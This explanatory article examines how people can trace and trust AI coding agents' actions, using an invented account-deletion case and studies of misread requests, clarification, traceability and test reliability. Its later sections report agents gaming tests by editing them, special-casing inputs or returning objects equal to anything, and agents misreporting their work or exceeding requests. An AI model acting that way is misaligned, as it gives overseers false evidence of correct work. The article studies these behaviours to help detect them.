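# Explaining and trusting what AI agents do, from a person's request through generated code to deployment

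## What happens between a person's request and an agent's action?

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the bug on the login page", and carries it out by reading files, editing code and running commands. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot can print code for someone to copy, while an agent can also save the code, run it, read the error message and try again. Coding agents came into wide use in 2025, and some now also release software and act on live systems, often without anyone following each step. When an action does harm, an investigator has to work back from the damage to the request, using whatever traces remain of the steps in between.

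### Model, harness, tools and loop

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how many projects on the code-hosting platform GitHub have adopted coding agents, defines such an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. Engineers call the ordinary software that supplies the loop and the tools the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven harnesses, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

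In each turn of the loop, the harness assembles a text from standing instructions, the person's request and the history of the run so far, and sends it to the model. The model replies with text, which the harness searches for a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something such as open a file or run the tests. If there is one, the harness executes it, adds the result to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call, or when the run reaches a limit on steps or cost. The stored history of messages, tool calls and results, in order, is called the trajectory of the run.

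The model never accesses files directly. Every action passes through the harness, so the harness is the obvious place to record actions and block them. It may prompt the user to confirm a command before running it. *YUL* (2026), a paper on software supply-chain security for coding agents, describes a stricter safeguard called a hook, which is a user-defined command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop, regardless of the model's judgment. A hook can block a tool call before it executes, in which case the model receives the hook's message instead of a result.

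The harness also controls what the model receives. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in a long run the harness may have to trim or summarise the history, and a detail that drops out at that point may play no part in the next step. Two agents with the same model can behave quite differently for this reason. The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool; Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, has 43 tools and a permission system. (The vocabulary has not settled. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* keeps "harness" for the instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the environment as components of their own.)

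### The pipeline, and an invented case

The loop is only part of the process that leads to a live system. Most teams keep their code under version control with a program such as Git, which stores every change as a "commit". A developer or an agent submits a set of commits to colleagues as a "pull request", which they merge into the main code if they accept it. The whole chain from the request to the live system, called the agent pipeline, has seven steps.

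| Step | Artefact it leaves | Question the artefact can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The prompt or ticket | What did the person ask for, in which words? |
| Specification | A plan or list of requirements, if anyone wrote one | Which reading of the request did the agent work from? |
| Code | The commit, with every line added or removed | What changed in the software? |
| Tests | The test files and the log of their runs | Which behaviour did the tests check, and with what result? |
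| Work report | The agent's closing message or its description of the pull request | What did the agent claim to have done? |
| Approval | The review record, with name, time and comments | Who accepted the change, and in which version? |
| Release and execution | Build and deployment logs, then the logs of the live system | Which code ran, when, under which account and on which data? |

The specification is the easiest artefact to skip. Strictly, it is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check code against, and an agent can start work without one. Some products offer a partial substitute, such as Claude Code's Plan Mode. Anthropic says that in this mode the agent first shows its plan, and the user can edit or approve the whole plan before the agent acts. If nobody uses such a feature, the agent's interpretation of the request may be recorded only in the code and, possibly,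 the trajectory.

Suppose an engineer at a mail-order company asks an agent to delete customer accounts that have been inactive for two years. The customer database records the date of each account's last login, so the agent takes "inactive" to mean "no login". It writes a nightly job that deletes accounts with no login in the past two years. It also writes two tests, which check that the job deletes an account whose last login was three years ago and keeps one whose last login was last week. Both pass. The agent reports that the job now removes accounts inactive for two years and that all tests pass. A colleague reads the pull request, finds short, clear code with passing tests, and approves it.

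After that, no person has to do anything. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* describes the usual arrangement, in which each upload of code triggers tests, builds and security scans, and code that passes deploys automatically. Manual releases are increasingly rare. That night the job deletes the records of 4,100 customers who order by telephone. They had been buying for years, but they had no reason to log in because staff typed in their orders.

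The code did what the tests required, and the work report matched the trajectory. The mistake was made earlier, between the request and the specification, where no document existed, and the code, tests and report were all based on the same misreading. Anthropic names this as a general risk of agents, since less human oversight leaves more room to misread what the user intended.

### Three questions after the deletion

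The company's managers will now ask what happened, and they may mean any of three things by it.

They may want to know what the agent did. Here the logs should be enough, but the answer has to separate the agent's actions from those of the program it wrote. The program used its own account to delete 4,100 accounts hours after the agent wrote it. An investigator therefore needs the commit showing what the agent wrote, the database log showing what the program deleted, and the deployment record that links the two.

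It is much harder to tell why the agent did it. The model may tend to equate activity with logins whatever the company. The login column may have been the first date the agent found in the database. An old newsletter script in the same code may already have defined "inactive" that way. Or the agent may have opened a page about telephone orders early on, and the harness may have trimmed it from the history. Each of these would produce exactly the same commit, but they call for different repairs: a clearer request, a corrected script, a change to the harness, or a different model.

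In *Inside the Scaffold*, a study of thirteen open-source coding agents, Rombaut (2026) similarly complains that studies of trajectories observe what agents do without examining the surrounding code that determines why. "Determines" seems too strong, since the model's training also matters, but he is right that a trajectory alone can leave the cause unclear. For example, an investigator who reads only the messages and tool calls may never learn that the harness removed a page before the model made its choice.

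The managers may also be asking whether the rules allowed the agent to do it. That depends on whether the engineer had the authority to order a mass deletion, whether the nightly job should have had the right to delete customers at all, and whether company policy required anyone else's consent. A log entry showing that the database accepted the command is evidence only that no technical barrier prevented the deletion.

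The answers to these questions are easy to confuse. An engineer who finds the line of code responsible knows what happened, and may think this also explains why. A convincing explanation can sound like an excuse, although it has no bearing on whether anyone had given permission. An action can also comply with every rule and still be a bad mistake, which may well be true in the invented case.

### Accountability, auditability and trust

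*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people mix up in everyday usage. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible, and lets an auditor see it. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

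Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. On these definitions it could hardly be otherwise, but it has practical consequences. Suppose the mail-order company has a rule that any bulk deletion needs the consent of the head of customer service. If the review record has a field for the colleague who approved the code and none for that consent, nobody can tell from the record whether the company kept its own rule. Nian and colleagues call such a verdict undecidable and treat it as a third outcome beside compliance and violation. More logging of the same kind would not help. The company would have had to decide beforehand to record that one fact. (They divide auditability into five dimensions, of which this is one.)

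This scheme largely omits the question of why the agent acted. Nian and colleagues have the auditor ask what happened, whether it complied and who or what was responsible. A company could answer all three questions about the deleted accounts and still not know how "inactive" came to mean "no login". The answers are probably not enough to prevent another such deletion. They may be enough to assign responsibility, although the engineer, the reviewer and the agent's supplier each did something fairly ordinary, so possibly none of them will be held responsible.

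Trust also needs to be separated from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system does what people rely on it to do, under the conditions in which they use it. Either can change without the other. The colleague who approved the deletion job may have seen thirty good pull requests from the same agent and read the next one faster. Her trust would have grown, but the agent would have been as likely as before to misread an ambiguous word. Similarly, Anthropic reports that users of its products sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests. Trust can also be too low. A team that has just lost 4,100 customers may refuse to let the agent rename a file, a task it would almost certainly do correctly. The aim is for people to base their trust on evidence of trustworthiness, which requires that such evidence exist.

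### What version control leaves out

Git, which software companies use to track changes to their code, keeps every version of every file, and its "blame" command shows who last changed each line and when. It doesn't record the reason for a change unless someone writes it down. Teams could live with this because the name usually led to a person. If a line looked odd, a colleague could ask its author, who might explain that telephone customers never log in, so the job checks their orders instead.

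With an agent, a commit can carry the name of someone who doesn't know why the code was written as it was. In the invented case, the commit may carry the engineer's name because the agent worked from her machine. She can say what she meant by "inactive", but not why the code tests for logins, because she never made that choice. Some agents do sign their work, and AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counted agent contributions across a million open-source repositories by looking for agents named as co-authors. But a signature only identifies the tool and doesn't explain its choices. Asking the agent afterwards would not reliably recover the reason either, because the run is over and a fresh session would read the same code as everyone else and compose a plausible explanation.

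When people wrote the code, there was normally someone who had made each decision and knew the business around it. That person was an imperfect source, since people forget, change jobs and rationalise their motives in hindsight, and many commit messages contain only the word "fix". De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, takes up the software researcher Ipek Ozkaya's point that architecture decisions capture why a system has its structure, not just what code exists. He expects engineers to spend less time on first drafts and more on stating intent and checking results. He draws on published research and public statements by prominent figures in the field, so this is an interpretation of where the work is going, not a measurement of it. If he is right, the reasons will need to be recorded separately, because no one will learn them by writing the code.

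Estimates of how much code this concerns vary. GitHub, which sells a coding agent, says that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an outside tracker, found signs of an agent in 32.5% of the public GitHub pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September. The two figures may both be right, since the tracker covers only public projects and can miss agents that leave no mark.

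Companies report higher figures for their own code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, Semafor reported in *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). His figure is also self-reported, and it measures code, whereas GitHub counts pull requests. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, warns that such company figures are not always comparable with one another, because some refer to new code and others to shipped code or to work done with AI assistance.

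Google adds that human developers review the code afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Often no one has read the code closely before the reviewer, who is also the last person who could ask what "inactive" was supposed to mean. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but code review held back part of the gain. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

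## Did the agent build what the person meant?

In the mail-order case, the engineer wrote "inactive" and the agent interpreted this as "no login". Most requests leave some detail like this for the agent to fill in. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the smaller example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, two programs can both fit the request but return different results. One returns 1, 2, 3, 4 because it keeps a single copy of each number, and the other returns 1, 3, 4 because it drops every number that occurs more than once. Lahiri argues that a human programmer would settle the question from knowledge of the field or by asking, whereas a model relies on patterns in its training data and typically writes the version that keeps one copy.

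Requests can be incomplete in different ways. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents ask about unclear tasks, takes clear programming problems and makes them unclear by omitting the goal, removing a constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A missing goal is hard to overlook because the agent has nothing to build, but an agent can keep working despite a vague term or a missing constraint. The engineer's request used the vague term "inactive" and left out the constraint that customers who still place orders must stay. The agent filled both gaps with one default, a login test, and nothing in the commit shows that the agent chose this test itself.

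### What developers objected to

In the largest study of such errors in real work, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026, and developers had made them public by committing their chat histories to GitHub or by opting into a logging tool. The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back against what it had done.

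A language model, GPT-5.4, read each full session and proposed 29,896 episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the same model discarded episodes that the quotations did not support. These often involved something the developer never complained about, or a step that seemed to be skipped but may have happened outside the log. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

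GPT-5.4 then labelled every episode by the kind of error, its cause, its consequences and how it ended. As a check, two researchers labelled 100 episodes by hand. They agreed with each other on 78% of the labels on average, and the model matched their reconciled labels 82% of the time. For causes the match was only 72%, so the figures on causes are less reliable than those on kinds of error.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
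|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.)

In the largest group, constraint violations, developers had stated what they wanted and the agent did something else. One asked for a minimal database change, to allow empty values in a single column, and got a full migration workflow. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of these violations to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Clearer wording would not have helped much in those cases, although a written constraint gives a reviewer something to compare the code with.

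Underspecified requests matter more for misread intent. The developer had left a consequential gap in 44.10% of those episodes, or about 12% of all episodes. In one session, a developer working on a page of memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader moves down. The developer then asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" The agent had called its design pagination throughout, and its only hint that it had chosen between designs was a remark that the page would be scrollable.

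Overreach often begins with a misreading, and 39.29% of the overreach episodes also have the misread-intent label. One developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape. The agent took the question for a complaint and changed the presentation's format, but the developer wanted every slide in landscape.

In 90.50% of episodes, the agent's errors led only to lost effort or trust, and just eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The logs showed a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes, or 1,504. According to the abstract, 91.49% of these visible resolutions required explicit correction by the user. The developer took over the work in another 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. How the other episodes ended is unknown. The self-correction figure is low partly because an episode counted only if a developer objected, which would normally exclude mistakes that the agent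 caught first.

The same rule excludes any error that no developer noticed. The study would have missed the deletion job, since the engineer and her colleague were both satisfied with it. It would also miss errors that a developer fixed in an editor without comment. Tang and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and add that people complain more readily when an agent breaks a rule than when it leaves a small bug they can fix themselves. Developers who publish their sessions are also likely to be early adopters. The shares therefore describe what such people objected to and don't measure how often agents misread a request. A misreading that produces code that runs without errors is probably among the easiest to miss.

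Even when a developer objected, the cause of the error was often unclear. The model classified 26.85% of episodes as ones where the log showed the failure but not its cause.

### Asking before building

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much this helps on 100 tasks drawn from real Upwork freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, a second model given the full requirements. Once the agent stops asking, the researchers copy the conversation into two separate runs. In one the agent builds the software, and in the other it answers questions about what the client wanted. The runs are separate because the agent could otherwise learn from a question such as "which cancellations qualify for a refund?" that refunds have conditions.

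Two models built software from an incomplete request with no questions allowed, from an incomplete request with questions allowed, and from the full requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every acceptance test on 6%, 49% and 75% of the tasks respectively, and GLM-5.3 Flash's did so on 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions thus closed somewhat more than half of the gap in pass rates between the incomplete request and the full requirements.

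The jump from 6% to 49% probably overstates how much intent the questions recovered. To pass the tests, a program must also accept the right commands and produce output in the right format, and an agent that cannot ask has to guess some of these details. The conditions were also favourable, because the instructions told the agent to seek clarification and the client always knew the answer. Real clients may not know it yet. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request but revealed later emerged after the first quarter of the exchange.

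An agent can also get a requirement wrong after the client has explained it. In the exam, nine models gave incorrect answers for between 2.8% and 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully disclosed. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 67 of the 100 tasks.

Questions take up the user's time, and a user who gets too many may start answering them without much thought, as happens with permission requests. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that filters out needless questions. It generates a program for each possible answer, runs the programs, and keeps the question only if they behave differently, which would rule out a question about a variable's name. For the deletion job, it would keep "Does a telephone order count as activity?" because the two programs would delete different customers. On a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, the method had the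 best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones with all four agents tested.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, has the user judge an example instead. It generates several candidate programs, searches for an input on which they give different results, and shows the user a possible result to accept or reject. Suppose the request is to find the elements two lists share. TiCoder might show the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the result 2, 2. If the user rejects it, that establishes that the result should contain no repeats, and the system discards the candidates that produce them. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. That is a large effect, but the group was small and worked on benchmark problems.

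This method depends on disagreement among the candidates. If all the programs the model writes equate activity with logins, they delete the same customers and TiCoder has no difference to ask the user about. *CONTRA*'s filter has a related limit, since it can only assess questions the system has already raised. Both work best when the model's interpretation of the request varies, and they may miss a misreading that it makes consistently.

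### Linking each part of the program to a reason

Suppose the agent does ask, and learns that telephone orders count. Somebody who reads the code a year later will want to know which lines exist because of that answer. A plan written before the code may not help, because one item in the plan can be spread over several functions, some of which may also serve other items.

*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) addresses this by building the program and the record of its parts together. Before any code exists, a planning model splits the task into a graph of smaller tasks, or nodes, and gives each a permanent identifier. Each node has a goal, a source for its inputs, a limit on running time and a contract. The contract specifies what the code may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. For the deletion job, one node might have the goal "find inactive accounts" and a contract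 requiring it to return every account whose last login is more than two years old.

Other model calls then write the code for each node and assemble the pieces. Every registered piece of code, including small helper functions, belongs to exactly one node, and still does after assembly. The system runs the whole program on a fixed set of checks, and a model also judges each node's code against its contract. AuditCoder records each finding under the node's identifier with the code version, and marks whether it comes from running the program or only from the model's judgment.

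If a check fails, the system uses fixed rules to find the node responsible. Candidates include the node that owns a line identified in an error message, a node that exceeded its time limit, and a node whose code the model has already rejected for a reason that fits the failure. If the evidence is ambiguous, the system leaves the program unchanged. Otherwise it declares which nodes it may change, rewrites only those and reruns every check. It keeps the new version only if the results are strictly better, and restores the old one if they are not. Huang and colleagues call this bounded repair. The system records the evidence, scope and outcome of each attempt.

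AuditCoder's bookkeeping does not seem to hurt its performance much. On 200 programming problems from the APPS benchmark, it solved 89.0% with a DeepSeek model and 89.5% with a Qwen model, against 87.0% and 88.5% for CodeSim, the strongest system it was compared with. On a benchmark of longer, class-level programs, it scored slightly below CodeSim. Huang and colleagues did not test whether such small differences persist over repeated runs.

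They then audited the records of the 200 DeepSeek runs. Of the 52 programs that failed at first, 44 received a repair attempt. Thirty of the repairs passed tests withheld from the system, and AuditCoder rolled back the other fourteen, as its rules required. The average repair was allowed to change 22% of the nodes, but the repairs that AuditCoder kept changed about 56% of the lines on average, because a single node can hold much of a program. In a separate test with planted faults, the declared scope contained the faulty node in 88 of 93 cases, and the system abstained in seven more.

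Averaged across tasks, 97.25% of the final records for the lowest-level nodes were complete, meaning only that the fields for code, contract, inputs and checks were not empty. A record counts as complete even if it lists a failed check or its contract misstates the task. In one record printed in the paper, the fields appear to conflict, because the visible line of code, taken by itself, accepts an input that the record lists as impossible.

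AuditCoder would also have recorded a correct match for the deletion job, despite the misreading, because the code tests for logins and the contract requires a login test. It links the code to the plan, which a model wrote. But the misreading would now be stated in one sentence of plain English, where the engineer or someone in customer service could spot it without reading any code. We don't know whether they would. Huang and colleagues did not measure how the records affect reviewers' accuracy, and they tested no large projects with many interdependent files.

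*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records a different kind of reason for code, the test failure that led to a repair. The system writes a program, has a model invent tests for it, and repairs whatever fails. It divides the code into snippets and orders them by key. A new snippet gets a key between those of its neighbours, so the unchanged snippets keep theirs. When a repair changes a snippet, the database stores the test that failed, the error text, the round of repair and the model's explanation. Old versions stay in the database, marked as disabled. A reader can pick a line and look up the failure that prompted it, which Git's "blame" command cannot show.

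The history covers only what changed, though. In the better of two configurations, on 30 small tasks such as converting Roman numerals, about 30% of snippets had a recorded failure. That figure is rough, because the results list changed snippets for some programs that supposedly needed no repair. For the other 70%, the database records only that the code dates from the first draft. This is better read as a sign that no test exposed a fault in those lines, although Alssadi and colleagues take it as a sign that the model wrote them correctly at the first attempt. The login test would have been in the first draft of the deletion job, so TraceCoder would have given no reason for it.

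The recorded reasons can also be spurious. Some of the generated tests expected the wrong output. In what Alssadi and colleagues call an illustrative case study, the repair model replaced a working shortcut in a calculator program with a much longer routine because of a security rule that the model itself had introduced. The history would correctly link the new lines to a failed test, but a reader could easily mistake the rule for something the user had asked for.

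An investigator can use AuditCoder's record to find which planned task a piece of code serves, and TraceCoder's to find which failure led to a change in it. To explain the deletion, the investigator would need a link from the code back to the engineer's own words and a note of where the agent had to add to them. Neither system was built to record those additions.

### Who checks the specification?

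Researchers who work on specifications largely concede that writing one only moves the problem. An agent that can misread a request when it writes code can also misread it when it writes a specification, and someone still has to notice. Lahiri calls checking specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user can say whether one is right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats this reliance on the user as inherent in the problem, not a design choice, and concludes that a specification must read almost like ordinary language so that a user who can't program can check it.

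Part of the checking can be automated. Lahiri proposes two measures of a specification that need only example inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is sound if it accepts all the correct outputs. Altering those outputs produces wrong ones, and the specification's completeness is the fraction of these it rejects. He applies both measures to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty result would satisfy it. The completeness measure revealed the flaw, and a one-symbol correction fixed it.

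*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) links each test to a single requirement in the original text. An automated prover checks whether the specification gives the right result on each test. A failure shows which requirement the specification gets wrong, so the system can repair the corresponding clause.

These methods catch specifications that don't match the written requirement, and the experts' mistake shows that people need this help. The methods don't check whether the requirement itself matches what the person wanted. If whoever labels the examples also thinks "inactive" means "no login", a specification based on logins will score perfectly on both measures.

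The objection is correct, but it makes a practical difference whether a person judges code, a plain sentence or an example. To find the error in the finished job, the engineer's colleague would have had to read database code and question the meaning of a word. A person who sees the sentence "delete every account with no login for two years" has a better chance of noticing it. An example would be better still. Almost anyone at the company could say whether to delete a customer who last logged in three years ago but ordered by telephone last week. The TiCoder study offers some evidence that people judge examples well, though a person or program must first come up with such an example.

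The format of the specification matters for the same reason. Lahiri criticises GitHub's Spec Kit, which organises an agent's work around requirements in ordinary language, because no program can check such requirements against the code. Programs can check requirements written in formal logic, but few users can read them. *FlowCheck* (2026) tries a compromise for people who build web applications without programming. Its rules describe only what a user can see and do in the application, which makes them readable on screen, and a conventional program checks them with the same result every time. This restriction means the language can express less. For example, it probably can't express a rule about a nightly job that has no screen.

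A harder problem is that most of this research concerns new, self-contained code. As Lahiri points out, most software development changes an existing system, so the intent includes everything the system already does and should go on doing. The engineer would never have thought to write "and keep the telephone customers", because keeping them was how the company had always worked. A specification of the change alone could state her request perfectly and still omit those customers.

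## What do passing tests show?

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A "test oracle" is whatever decides whether a result is right. It can be a value worked out by hand, an older program that already does the job, or a person looking at the screen. Some oracles need no knowledge of the program's purpose. A fuzz test, for instance, feeds a program random input and counts only crashes and hangs as failures.

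For the deletion job, the oracle was the agent's own idea of the right result. The agent's two tests would have caught a coding error such as a reversed comparison, but not the misreading, because the agent based both the code and the tests on it. Someone from customer service might have written a test that included a telephone customer, and that test would have failed.

An agent's tests can also be weak even when the agent understood the task. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. The agents turned each manual into a checklist of features, and the checklist into tests. For "less", which displays long text files one screen at a time, 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, but eleven command-line options had no effect because the program read them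 and never used them. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything.

### How far a pass should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose that 80% of an agent's patches (proposed changes to code) are correct. Correct patches pass the tests 98% of the time, and wrong ones pass 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but they make the calculation easy to follow. The chance that a patch is correct, given that it passed, is

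P(correct | pass) = (0.80 × 0.98) / (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.40) ≈ 0.91

Now suppose the agent can make wrong patches pass, either by editing the tests or by writing code that gives the expected answer only for the test inputs. Wrong patches then pass 90% of the time. For 1,000 patches, the two cases compare as follows.

| | Agent leaves the tests alone | Agent can bend the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches that pass | 784 of 800 | 784 of 800 |
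| Wrong patches that pass | 80 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| All patches that pass | 864 | 964 |
| Share of passing patches that are correct | 91% | 81% |

In the second case, a reviewer learns almost nothing from a pass, since 80% of the patches were correct to begin with. A team that watches only its overall pass rate would get the opposite impression, because that rate rises from 86% to 96%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. In the first case the ratio is 98 to 40, or about 2.5, so a pass raises the odds that a patch is correct from 4 to 1 to almost 10 to 1. In the second it is 98 to 90, and the odds barely move. (All this assumes that the tests actually ran, which an agent may claim falsely.)

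A second test would raise confidence from 91% to 96% if it missed errors independently of the first. But tests by the same author often miss the same errors, so 1,217 passes are much weaker evidence than 1,217 independent passes would be. For an error like the one in the deletion job, the ratio is close to 1, because a job that equates activity with logins will pass login tests no matter how many are run.

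### Passing without solving the task

It is hard to measure how often agents cheat on the tests for ordinary tasks, because someone has to judge whether each pass is legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks whose tests an agent cannot pass honestly. The tasks come from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which consists of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from open-source projects. A language model changed the tests so that they contradicted the task description.

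In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected value, so that a test might require 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original check and added one that contradicted it. The instructions told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had violated the instructions. For SWE-bench, it also discarded any altered test that passed with the original human fix or with no fix at all.

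GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote a special case for the tested input, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything. A few programs counted how often the test had called them so that they could return two different outputs for the same input.

GPT-5's cheating rate on the short, conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. GPT-5 cheated on just 9% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks when it could end the run by flagging the task for a human. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

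These models date from 2025 or earlier. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three newer models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All of Sonnet's passes were on one-off tasks, where its rate was 43%, and each time it had fitted its code to the altered test. The agents had more tools than in the original LiveCodeBench runs, so the figures don't show whether newer models cheat more than GPT-5 did.

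Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions again had a large effect. On the same 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with no added sentence, 6 times when told that the session was recorded, and once when told not to special-case tests. It solved the unaltered tasks as often as before.

"Cheating" may be the wrong word for some of these runs. A programmer who finds a test that contradicts the description might reasonably assume the test reflects the customer's latest decision. That would help explain why the behaviour nearly disappeared after a plain instruction. But a customer who had changed the rule would want the new rule applied everywhere, and a special case for one input only makes the test pass.

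If wrong patches in the invented example passed as often as GPT-5 passed the one-off SWE-bench tasks, a pass would raise confidence to about 84%. That figure is probably too low for everyday work, where agents produce most wrong patches by mistake and have no reason to look for a shortcut.

### Tests that are too strict or too loose

Tests can also mislead when the agent hasn't changed them. The best evidence comes from audits of two benchmarks that companies used to compare coding models. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers screened for fairness in 2024. For each problem, the model gets a bug report and the code but not the tests, and it succeeds if all the tests pass.

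OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, and these faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

Most of these faults cause tests to reject correct code. In one problem, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests cover three.

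A test like this mainly makes a failure weaker evidence that a patch is wrong. If only 65% of the correct patches in the invented example passed, 280 correct patches and 120 wrong ones would fail, so a failed patch would more likely be correct than wrong. A passing patch would still be correct 87% of the time.

Passing an overly strict test can be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning text mentioned the later software version that introduced it. The model had evidently learned about the change in training, so it passed partly from memory.

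The audit was unlikely to find many tests that accept wrong code, because OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 often failed, and o3 would have passed such tests. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, did find some in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. A review by AI agents and a researcher classed 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers classed 249 as broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, the problem that engineers most often chose was "low-coverage tests", meaning tests that let an incomplete fix pass. The agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

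The two reviews disagreed more about low coverage than about any other fault, perhaps because reviewers have to work out for themselves which tests are missing. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could have missed loose tests in other tasks.

OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

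### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In a study published in March, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used reviews by the software's maintainers instead of tests to judge patches. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, along with 47 that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know which were which.

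The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although these had all been accepted before. METR therefore scored the agents relative to that figure, so an acceptance rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests. The agents' average score was 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

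Maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, but not always because the code was wrong. Some patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise, and METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap between passing tests and passing review may well be smaller now. However, METR favoured the agents in one respect by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

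METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, gives a rough idea of how much work patches can need after passing tests. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff closely reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but METR estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of repair on average. One of them lacked part of the core function.

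### Hidden tests and planted faults

The simplest defence against agents cheating on tests is to hide the tests. When Zhong and colleagues did this, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still write special cases for the tests in their code.

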